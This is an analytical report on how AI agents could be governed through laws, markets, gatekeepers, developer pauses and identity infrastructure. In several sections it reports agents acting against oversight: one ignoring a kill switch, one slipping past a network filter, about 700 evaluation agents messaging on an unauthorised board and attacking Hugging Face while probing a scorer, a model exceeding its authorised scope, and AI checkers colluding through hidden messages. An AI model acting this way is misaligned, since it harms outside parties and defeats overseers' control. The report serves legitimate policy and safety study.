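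Rules can also protect large firms from competition. If audits and legal advice cost $5 million a year, they take 10% of the revenue of a company with $50 million in revenue, but 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Revenue thresholds like California's largely avoid this problem, but they also exempt small companies with dangerous agents. Differences between state laws add to the cost of compliance, so many companies would prefer a single national law.

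A national law could be weaker than the state laws it replaced. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since outlined a version that would replace only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte hasn't yet agreed to her changes.

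Supporters of compulsory rules reply that voluntary limits fail when caution would make a company lose its lead, as in the race model. The accord lets each company choose its own controls and auditor, so a company under pressure could choose lenient ones. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that wants compulsory audits, told AP for *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee. If so, outside auditors will need more access each year, and a company is less likely to grant it voluntarily when the audit results could delay its product.

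I would be wrong to treat all regulation as equal here, since the bills before Congress differ greatly in what they would stop.

| Proposal | What it would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use | The secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown | It covers only systems offered to others, with over $100 million in training costs and at least $500 million in revenue the year before |
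| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban the release of superintelligence, and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists | Officials would need to decide which systems count |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist | Officials would need a test for that ability |

The kill-switch bill has the heaviest stated penalties, up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it excludes incidents during structured testing, so it probably wouldn't have covered the July attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is better suited to such cases because it extends to internal use. A shutdown order also works only if the agent can actually be shut down, and Tom's Hardware reports in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting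 hacking attacks* that one OpenAI agent failed to respond to a kill switch.

What a ban covers depends heavily on how it defines the prohibited systems. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the criteria for superintelligence in the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. A ban on systems that meet any one of these criteria might cover models already in use, while a ban only on systems that meet all of them might not apply until a system had become very hard to stop.

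Michael Cohen and colleagues made a more precise case for a ban in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), which concerns agents trained to plan over long periods to maximise a reward. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind might behave well only during tests, so passing them would be little evidence that it is safe. A test realistic enough to fool it might also give it a chance to do real harm. They therefore proposed that governments prohibit the most capable of these agents and track the resources needed to build them. The argument is strong for agents that can reliably detect tests, but it gives little reason to ban a weaker agent that testers can safely confine.

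Licensing would allow some of these agents under conditions. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate in 2023 that a new agency license AI systems above a certain level of capability. A licence for agents could also limit how long an agent runs, how much it spends and whether it can copy itself. These limits would restrict open-ended agency more directly than a computing-power threshold does, and would let a regulator approve a coding agent that runs overnight without approving one that looks for its own projects.

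Bans and licences work best against companies with offices, bank accounts and large data centres. An anonymous programmer who adds a harness to an open-weight model needs none of these and won't apply for a licence. To restrain that programmer, a government would have to act before a company published the model's weights.

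## Market pressure and developers' own limits

Even without a law, customers can restrain an agent by refusing to buy it. The best-known case for this kind of restraint is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change a great deal, as electricity and the internet did, but only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. According to the magazine Prospect, they think AI will take decades to transform most fields even if models keep improving quickly, partly because of safety failures and rare situations that nobody planned for.

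A business that gives an agent access to its bank account will pay for many of the agent's mistakes, so it has reason to start with small jobs and give the agent more permissions as its record improves. An agent that misreads instructions would fail at small jobs and never get large ones. A developer that wants to sell autonomy therefore has to make its agents reliable first. Agents with open-ended agency will probably be the last to earn this trust, because a buyer can't test an agent on tasks the agent hasn't chosen yet.

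Self-driving cars are a good example. Fortune (2024) contrasts Waymo, which kept expanding, with General Motors' Cruise, which had to recall its cars after an accident in 2023. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next year, after spending more than $10 billion. But California's regulators, rather than Cruise's passengers, had taken its cars off the road, so the case shows what customers and regulators can do together. The public may also demand more of machines than of people. After a Waymo car allegedly killed a cat in San Francisco in 2025, a columnist at Semafor argued that driving far better than humans wasn't nearly good enough.

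Hospitals are expert buyers with a strong interest in accuracy, but hundreds of them in America adopted a tool for predicting sepsis before anyone had published good evidence that it worked. University of Michigan researchers later reported, in 2021, that the tool, made by the health-records company Epic, missed two thirds of their hospital's sepsis patients. Prospect notes that Narayanan and Kapoor studied software for predicting conditions such as sepsis, and that it often failed in real use.

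### Failures that customers can't see coming

Carlsmith agrees that a badly behaved AI is often a poor product. GPT-3, for instance, seemed to know a lot about medicine, but users had trouble getting at that knowledge because its developer had trained it to continue text rather than to help. But his earlier point about testing also applies to customers. They can judge only the behaviour they have seen, and an agent that does well for a year can still fail in a new situation.

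Tests can also reward a system for looking safe. Carlsmith repeats a story about the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from multiplying too fast. After each mutation, Ofria's program measured how fast the organism copied itself in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it. When Ofria varied the test so that they couldn't recognise it, the organisms evolved to copy quickly only some of the time, so some of them passed.

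Selection favoured the organisms that passed, even though they couldn't plan. A market selects in a similar way, since customers keep the agents that seem trustworthy. This makes agents more trustworthy only when customers can tell which ones really are. Customers also have little reason to drop an agent that serves them well at a stranger's expense, for example by sending spam.

Companies and their customers learn by trial and error, which works when each error does limited damage. After an aircraft crashes, for example, the industry can fix the design. Carlsmith compares a highly capable agent that seeks power to an engineered virus that has escaped a laboratory, because it may become harder to stop as it spreads. If he is right, customers would learn of the most serious failures too late for market pressure to prevent them.

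### What evidence would separate the two views

As with the trial of 1,000 payments, a clean record can't rule out rare failures. If an agent completes n independent tasks without a serious failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tasks, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. If customers then gave the agent 10 million tasks a month, about 3,000 of them could end in serious failure. This estimate also assumes that the new tasks resemble the old ones, which Carlsmith doubts.

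Better measurements of reliability would help. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper in which Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time. One always fails at the same tenth of tasks, so its owner can learn not to assign it those tasks. The other fails at random and will complete ten tasks in a row only 35% of the time. A test that reports only the average would rate them equally. Narayanan also says in slides for a World Bank conference that a model's test results don't show whether a product built on it is useful.

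If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, researchers should find that agents that cause serious harm have usually made more small mistakes beforehand, and that deployers reduce an agent's permissions after it fails. If Carlsmith is right, some of the worst failures should come from agents with excellent records, soon after they gain new permissions or when they can tell that nobody is testing them. Researchers could check these predictions by giving agents the same tasks in tests and in ordinary use, and recording each agent's permissions and earlier mistakes whenever it causes serious harm.

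The incidents of 2026 don't settle the question, because many of them happened before any customer could judge the product. Even after release, customers may learn about problems late. Kim (2026) reports in *Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says* that users of Perplexity's Comet browser sued the company in November, alleging that it collected their browsing histories even after they opted out. If the allegation is true, they had trusted a browser whose data collection they couldn't see.

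### Gatekeepers

Even an agent with satisfied customers needs other companies' services. Each of these gatekeepers can limit it in a different way.

| Gatekeeper | What it can observe | How it can limit an agent | What it gains by admitting agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests and replies | Refuse a request or close the account | Fees for tokens |
| Cloud host | Network traffic and who pays | Shut down the server | Rent |
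| Payment network | Amounts and sellers | Decline a payment or cap spending | Transaction fees |
| Website | Clicks, logins and orders | Block the agent or demand proof that a person is present | Sales |

Partial limits on agents are often more useful than refusing them outright. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced programmes that give agents their own payment credentials, so a cardholder can let an agent spend money without handing over the card number. A spending cap is one of the few controls that would still work on an agent that chose its own goals, because it limits what the agent can spend whatever it decides to do.

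A refusal to serve an agent restrains it only if the agent can't go elsewhere. If an agent could run on any of five cloud hosts, and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing it, the chance that at least one would accept it would be 67%. A website's refusal is harder to get around, because an agent that wants to buy from a particular store needs that store's consent or a way to get in without it.

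### Amazon v. Perplexity

The largest legal fight over that kind of consent concerns Comet, Perplexity's browser, which has an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. In 2024, Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop sending shopping agents to its store, and Perplexity agreed but resumed when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to reveal the assistant in this string, which made the assistant harder for Amazon to block. Amazon still blocked it once, and the companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the string.

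Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the main federal hacking law and a similar California law. Its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), described Comet's visits as trespass using code rather than a lockpick. Perplexity called Amazon a bully. It claimed Amazon's real objection was that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

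Amazon initially won an order from Judge Maxine Chesney, issued on 9 March 2026, that banned Perplexity's shopping assistant from Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she considered the assistant to need Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The appeals court suspended the ban before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

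On 4 August the appeals court overturned the ban. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) depends on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The hacking law punishes "whoever" enters a computer without authorisation, and Smith concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the help of the assistant, which he called "a tool, not a person".

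Amazon had relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held a company called Power Ventures liable for sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Smith answered that the court in that case had assumed, without examining the question, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. He also noted that the hacking law is mainly criminal, so courts must resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation might have exposed shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

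The ruling is narrow. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, or under this one if new evidence showed that it controlled the assistant more closely, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) therefore describes the developers' protection as only potential. Developers of agents with open-ended agency would probably get even less protection. Smith could attribute the visit to a user who had asked for a purchase, but an agent pursuing a project of its own would choose websites that no user had asked it to visit.

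Amazon asked the full appeals court to review the decision, arguing that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

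At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). She then dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, Eslinger reported on 1 December (*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The remaining claims could test what the August ruling left open, including how much control Perplexity has over the assistant.

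On 20 September, Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's personal assistant Muse, without waiting for a court ruling. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the stores Muse could use. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use those details without seeing them. The block took effect within hours, whereas ten months of litigation had not produced a lasting ban on Comet. But a block works only while the website can recognise the agent. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that a browser agent clicks the same links and buttons as its user, so it can work on a site whether or not the owner approves.

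### When a website gains by admitting agents

A store that blocks agents hopes their users will come back and shop in person. Suppose a store earns $3 from the goods in each order and another $2 from advertisements that a human shopper sees. An agent ignores the advertisements and costs the store 50 cents in extra returns and fraud checks, so the store earns $2.50 from its order. If the store blocks the agents of 100 customers and 70 of them come back in person, it earns $350. It would have earned only $250 by admitting the agents. If only 40 come back, it earns $200 and should have admitted them. In general, admitting agents pays when the share of customers who would come back is below:

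profit from an agent's order / profit from a person's order

Here the threshold is 50%. If the agent's developer paid the store $1 per order, the threshold would rise to 70%.

A dominant store can therefore refuse agents, while a small one may need them to find customers at all. Amazon has advertising revenue to protect, nearly $20 billion a quarter according to Digiday's *Amazon’s auction trial puts agentic advertising’s trust problem in focus*. Etsy, a much smaller marketplace, began letting people buy from its American sellers inside ChatGPT in September 2025, and the sellers paid OpenAI a fee on each sale.

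Amazon also wants to supply the agents itself. In November it announced that its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, would complete purchases by text message, according to CNA's *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa*. It has also tested a feature that buys from other companies' websites, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that Amazon was talking to outside developers about possible partnerships. Payments Dive reads the lawsuit as an attempt to admit outside agents on Amazon's own terms, and this evidence supports that reading better than it supports a general objection to agents.

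Gatekeepers are therefore an unreliable safety control. Amazon's concerns about passwords and undisclosed agents are reasonable, but it would also have a financial reason to block a perfectly safe agent that reduced its advertising revenue and to admit a riskier but lucrative one. A developer that uses an agent only internally may also control several of the points where the agent could be blocked, since it supplies the model and may run the computers.

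### Pauses and a shelved release

Developers can also restrain themselves, and in 2026 some did.

| Limit | What came before it | How long it lasted | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | The July attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, though the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | Mainly OpenAI's own statements |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent evaded a network filter during training | No fixed end when OpenAI announced it | Mainly OpenAI's own statements |
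| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | No new release date in the first reports | Whether the model was on sale, but not the tests |
| Anthropic's halted tests and training | Claude models breached three organisations | Several weeks | Mainly Anthropic's own statements |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the August pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that prepares a model for use in products. The pause probably caused only a short delay. OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after it restarted the largest run. If a new model would earn an extra $500 million a month until a rival matched it six months later, a two-week delay would cost about $230 million, or 8% of those extra earnings. A company that fears lawsuits or an inquiry might accept that loss out of self-interest.

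OpenAI went further with its September pause, saying it would stop all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. Read literally, this includes internal use, so OpenAI's researchers would have lost their best agents. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traced the pause to an agent that got past a filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, but the Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

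GPT-6.1 Astra is the most relevant case for open-ended agency. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model that goes beyond the limits of its task is close to one with no list of permitted actions. OpenAI postponed or gave up sales of a finished product, though it could still sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

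On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused training in higher-risk environments. This probably slowed some research, but Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day. Halting evaluations also carries a safety risk, because a developer that stops testing for dangerous abilities may discover them later than it otherwise would.

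### From a pledge to pause to conditions for pausing

Anthropic had once promised a much larger sacrifice. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change made the policy less demanding for Anthropic, and the main reason for it seems to have been competition, since no accident had prompted it.

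A serious argument for the new condition is that if a cautious developer pauses alone, less cautious rivals may reach dangerous capabilities first. But if three developers are within two months of one another and each would pause only with a six-month lead, none of them will pause, even if all three would prefer a joint pause to a race. The condition therefore prevents a pause when the race is closest, which is also when the race model predicts the most danger.

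Anthropic's new policy gives outsiders more to examine. It requires public plans for safety work and reports on risk, and METR has reviewed part of one report. It is easier to check whether Anthropic publishes these documents than whether it would have kept its old promise, but outsiders still can't easily check its judgement that a rival is too close for it to stop.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI was starting to improve itself "across the industry". He proposed that developers admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally. The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was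 unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety concerns.

A developer that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time but doesn't have to slow down, which may explain why rivals agreed to it so quickly. Admitting them could still matter a great deal, because evaluators inside a company could see whether it had really stopped a training run and what its staff did instead. METR worked with Anthropic's data for eleven weeks, which shows that such access is possible, but Anthropic's redactions show that what the public learns depends heavily on who controls publication.

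### Caution, or damage control

The hopeful interpretation of these events is that developers will accept real losses for safety. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence, because the company acted on test results before it had sold the model to anyone. It was also evidently willing to hold back a product while rivals went ahead, as Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

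A sceptic would say that developers act only after harm has occurred, and mostly when their rivals do the same. OpenAI's August pause followed an attack on another company, and Anthropic's measures followed breaches of three organisations. Both companies cut back at about the same time, so neither risked falling far behind the other. Anthropic explicitly acknowledges the importance of rivals in its revised policy.

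The sceptical interpretation explains the August pauses better, but OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits the hopeful one better. That decision also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since an agent that exceeds its authority is a poor product and could bring lawsuits, and California had already opened its investigation into OpenAI by late September. The decision therefore can't show whether OpenAI would hold back a popular agent that endangered only people other than its customers.

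Rivals' product launches are also weak evidence about whether those companies slowed down, because they had probably trained the models months earlier. A better test would be a long pause that a developer began before any accident and while its closest rival continued, with outside evaluators confirming that the computers had stopped. No pause in 2026 met all of these conditions.

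## Governing systems of many interacting agents

Courts, regulators, customers and developers mostly judge one agent, or one company's product, at a time. But agents that each stay within their limits can still do harm together. Suppose a company lets an agent spend up to $100 without approval, and the agent starts 1,000 copies of itself to finish sooner. If the limit applies to each copy, the copies can spend $100,000 in total. The company could set one limit for all of them, but a shop could enforce it only if it knew which copies share it.

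People can also get around safeguards against misuse by dividing a task between models. Someone who wants malicious software can ask a capable model to solve the difficult but innocent-looking parts, then have a weaker model with fewer safeguards write the harmful part. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that a group of agents can have dangerous abilities or goals that no single member has.

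### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort these failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | The agents' goals | What people want | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | Two cars make way for an ambulance in incompatible ways |
| Conflict | Different | Cooperation | Fishing agents empty a shared lake |
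| Collusion | Usually different, but all gain by cooperating | Competition | Sellers' agents keep prices high |

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only 2 of 40. Each model followed its own rules correctly, so a test of either one alone would have missed the problem. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except when the agents have no time to communicate.

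Conflict is harder to remove because an agent can cause it by serving its owner well. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can choose later. In a town with 50 restaurants of 20 tables each, 20 such assistants would book all 1,000 tables.

In tests, agents have also done badly at sharing resources. In a benchmark called GovSim, groups of agents managed a lake, a pasture or industrial pollution. The best of 15 language models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. More capable agents won't necessarily do better, since they may also be better at taking a larger share.

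Collusion matters inside AI companies as well as in markets. Developers increasingly use one AI system to check another, as Anthropic does on its internal platform. This check fails if the two systems collude, and agents might be able to hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text.

### How pricing programs learned to collude

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple learning programs would collude without being told to. Two programs sold competing products in a simulated market and couldn't send each other messages. In each round, both chose one of 15 prices at the same time. Each program stored only the previous round's prices and learned by trial and error which choices brought the most profit over time.

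Each product cost 1 to make. Two fully competing firms would have charged about 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would have charged about 1.92. The researchers measured collusion with this ratio:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The ratio is 0% under full competition and 100% if the programs earn as much as a monopolist. With two programs, it averaged 85% over 1,000 runs. It fell to 64% with three programs and 56% with four, so adding competitors reduced collusion but didn't end it.

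The programs had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to lower its price, the other lowered its own in the next round, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The first program usually lost more in this short price war than it had gained from the cut.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far more than a real shop could try on its customers. A firm could, however, train its software in a simulation first. Hadfield and Koh cite research that traces such collusion to programs trying too few alternatives. Making the programs try more alternatives pushed prices back towards the competitive level.

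There is some evidence of the same effect outside simulations. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report that margins later rose by 28% in local markets with two stations. This evidence is less direct than the experiment because the economists who studied those stations had to infer from price patterns which ones used the software.

Competition law usually looks for an agreement between firms, and Calvano's programs made none. An auditor who tested one program alone would find only that it set prices to make a profit. To detect the collusion, the auditor would have to test the programs together or watch market prices.

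### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook in late January 2026 as a social network where AI agents could post and people could only watch. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw. Owners gave their agents a file of instructions, and the agents then returned every few hours to read and comment. They exchanged technical tips, complained about their owners, debated whether they were conscious and founded a joke religion called Crustafarianism.

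*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) cites a count of more than 770,000 registered agents on Moltbook, of which about 90,700 (12%) were active over the first three weeks. The security company Wiz found 1.5 million registered agents in Moltbook's own database, belonging to about 17,000 people, or 88 per person (*Hacking Moltbook*, 2026). One person could register a huge number of accounts with a short program, so neither total shows how many distinct agents took part.

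People also wrote some of the posts. Moltbook had no reliable way to check that an account belonged to an AI, and a person could post by sending the right request to the site. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to detect human involvement, because an agent that runs on a schedule posts at regular intervals and a person's prompting disrupts the pattern. Li found that none of the viral episodes had started with a clearly autonomous agent. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that agents left to interact will develop goals of their own.

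Moltbook, a site where AI agents post, is evidence of how quickly people will connect agents without securing them. Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's main database, which contained 1.5 million login tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. An attacker could have taken over any account or rewritten its posts. Since agents read those posts, and some had access to their owners' email, hidden instructions in a single altered post could have reached thousands of inboxes. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of Wiz's warning.

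### The July attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI believed that the agents in the evaluation were isolated from one another, but METR reported on 26 August that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, they overstepped while pursuing an assigned task, as agents did in most of the year's other incidents. But METR inferred this from records of the agents' reasoning and behaviour, and the 700 agents may not all have had the same motive.

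The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. That was seven days after the attack ended, even though one company ran all the agents and kept records of what they did. Attribution would probably take longer if the agents belonged to many owners, some of whom wanted to hide.

OpenAI ran all 1,200 agents, so nobody had to decide whether to count them as one agent or many. That question matters more for penalties aimed at the agents. If they were treated as one agent, the penalty would also fall on about 500 that took no part. Treating them as separate agents would require deciding what each of the other 700 had done.

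### Identifiers tied to a responsible party

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity links each of an agent's actions to a responsible person or company, much as banking rules link payments to known customers. "Thick" identity separates agents from one another according to their goals. It is harder to establish because agents can copy themselves, merge their work, run on several companies' models and disappear when a task ends.

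Hadfield and Koh point out that human identity also depends on institutions. States register births, and firms must register before they can use the courts. A government could similarly allow an agent to make contracts only if an accountable person or firm had registered it. The registered party might still object to paying for something it couldn't have foreseen, so Hadfield and Koh expect agents to need new liability rules as well.

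A shop could check a registered agent the way a browser checks a website. The agent would sign its messages with a secret key, and the shop would check the signature against a public key in the registry. Arbel and colleagues expect this check to take milliseconds. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues compare such shared systems to HTTPS, which secures web traffic, and suggest that an identifier could also carry certificates about how an agent behaves.

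By 2026 parts of this existed, but Arbel and colleagues were still proposing the public registry. In February NIST, the US government's standards body, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and control their access. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, so an agent's owner can usually ignore them.

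### Records and revocable permissions

An identifier shows whose agent acted, but a court also needs to know what the agent did. Arbel and colleagues propose that every action carry a signature that investigators could trace to the owner. Ruan wants agents to write to a log that can be added to but not edited. Most companies that run agents already keep some records, but each keeps its own, and a dispute between several firms may require records from all of them.

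Keeping every record forever isn't obviously best. Hadfield and Koh ask whether one accidental breach of contract should put an agent on a permanent blacklist. They also describe a model by the economist Harry Pei in which participants can manipulate their own records. In this model, cooperation always breaks down if participants are long-lived, but can sometimes survive if they have medium lifespans. A persistent agent could be very long-lived, so it is very important to prevent it from editing its own history.

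Permissions let an owner act before the harm is complete. An agent with a master key could give each of its copies a limited token. One copy could be allowed to read network settings and another to buy goods worth up to $100, and both tokens could expire that evening. A shop would reject a purchase outside the token's limits. Revoking the token stops the next purchase but can't reverse a completed one.

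Ordinary software has used tokens like these for years, and several newer protocols extend the idea to agents. A protocol is an agreed format that lets systems from different makers work together.

| Protocol | First published by | What it lets an agent do | What it can't guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic, November 2024 | Use outside tools and data | That the tool is safe |
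| Agent2Agent | Google, April 2025 | Describe its abilities and exchange tasks with other agents | That the description is true |
| x402 | Coinbase, May 2025 | Pay for a web request, usually with a digital currency | That anyone knows who owns the agent |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Google, September 2025 | Show signed proof of what its user authorised | That it understood the user correctly |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe, September 2025 | Complete a purchase from a participating shop | That the purchase was a good one |

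These protocols make agents more useful by letting them trade with strangers, but they also increase the number of interactions that can go wrong. Google's payments protocol preserves evidence of what the user approved, which helps with later disputes. None of the five protocols covers an agent that doesn't use it.

### Disputes, deposits and market rules

Somebody then has to decide who was at fault. Ruan proposes separating three jobs that one agent often does alone: setting the rules of a task, carrying it out and judging the result. An independent checker would examine the result before any irreversible step, and serious disputes would go to a "Judicial DAO", an organisation that its members govern through software. Chan and colleagues also suggest ways to undo an agent's actions, as a bank can sometimes reverse a payment.

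Ruan's working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its main case study illustrates a design but does not test it. The paper comes from the NetX Foundation, whose scheme would run on its own digital token, so Ruan has an interest in the paper's conclusions. A private tribunal of this kind can enforce its decisions only against money inside the system. For anything else, a victim would need an ordinary court.

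Deposits make that money available in advance. In Ruan's scheme, participants "stake" tokens and lose some of them if they break the rules, as already happens on some cryptocurrency networks. If breaking a rule would earn G and the chance of detection is p, a deposit B deters the offence only when:

p × B > G

Suppose a fraud would earn $50,000 and investigators catch one in five offenders. The deposit must then exceed $250,000 to deter the fraud. If money costs a business 8% a year, that deposit costs it $20,000 a year, which a large firm can afford more easily than a small one. A deposit in a scheme's own token may also lose its value when the scheme fails, which is when victims need it.

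Some market rules work without identifying who is trading. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes before largely recovering, and automated trading probably made the fall worse. American exchanges now pause trading in a share if its price moves too far too quickly. The pause applies equally to people, simple programs and AI agents, so regulators don't need to know their goals.

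Rules against collusion are harder to design. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a review of methods that have worked on people, including penalties, leniency for whistleblowers, audits and changes to the market. According to the review, agents may change identity or adapt to the rules, and harmful collusion can be hard to distinguish from useful cooperation. A marketplace can also give more visibility to sellers that cut their prices, which makes undercutting more profitable and collusion harder to sustain.

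### One loss under each institution

Suppose two food companies, Alder and Birch, use agents to buy cooking oil at online auctions. Each company tells its agent to beat any rival's bid by 2%, up to $1,500 a tonne. An unregistered third agent buys 300 tonnes at $1,000 a tonne and offers them for sale. It then uses a second account to bid against its own customers.

After 20 increases of 2%, the price reaches $1,486 a tonne. Alder, Birch and a school caterer, whose staff bid by hand, each buy 100 tonnes and overpay by $48,600. The third agent takes $145,800 in cryptocurrency and closes both accounts. Neither company's agent has broken its instructions, and either would have passed if tested alone.

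| Institution | Who can be identified | Who can be stopped | Who can be made to pay the caterer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts only | Alder and Birch | The third agent, until it opens new accounts | Alder and Birch, if a court finds them careless |
| Voluntary identifiers | Alder and Birch | The same | The same |
| Compulsory identifiers | The third agent's owner as well, if the registration is genuine | Every account the owner has registered | The owner, or an auction site that failed to check |
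| Shared records | Nobody new, but they show that two accounts worked together | Nobody directly | Nobody new, though a claim is easier to prove |
| Revocable permissions | Nobody new | Alder's and Birch's agents, if someone notices during the auction | Nobody new |
| Dispute settlement | Nobody new | Any payment the site still holds | Whoever has money within the tribunal's reach |
| Deposit | Nobody new | A seller that can't provide the deposit | The third agent, from its deposit |
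| Pause after a 10% price rise | Nobody new | All bidders above $1,100 | Nobody new, but the caterer overpays by at most $10,000 |

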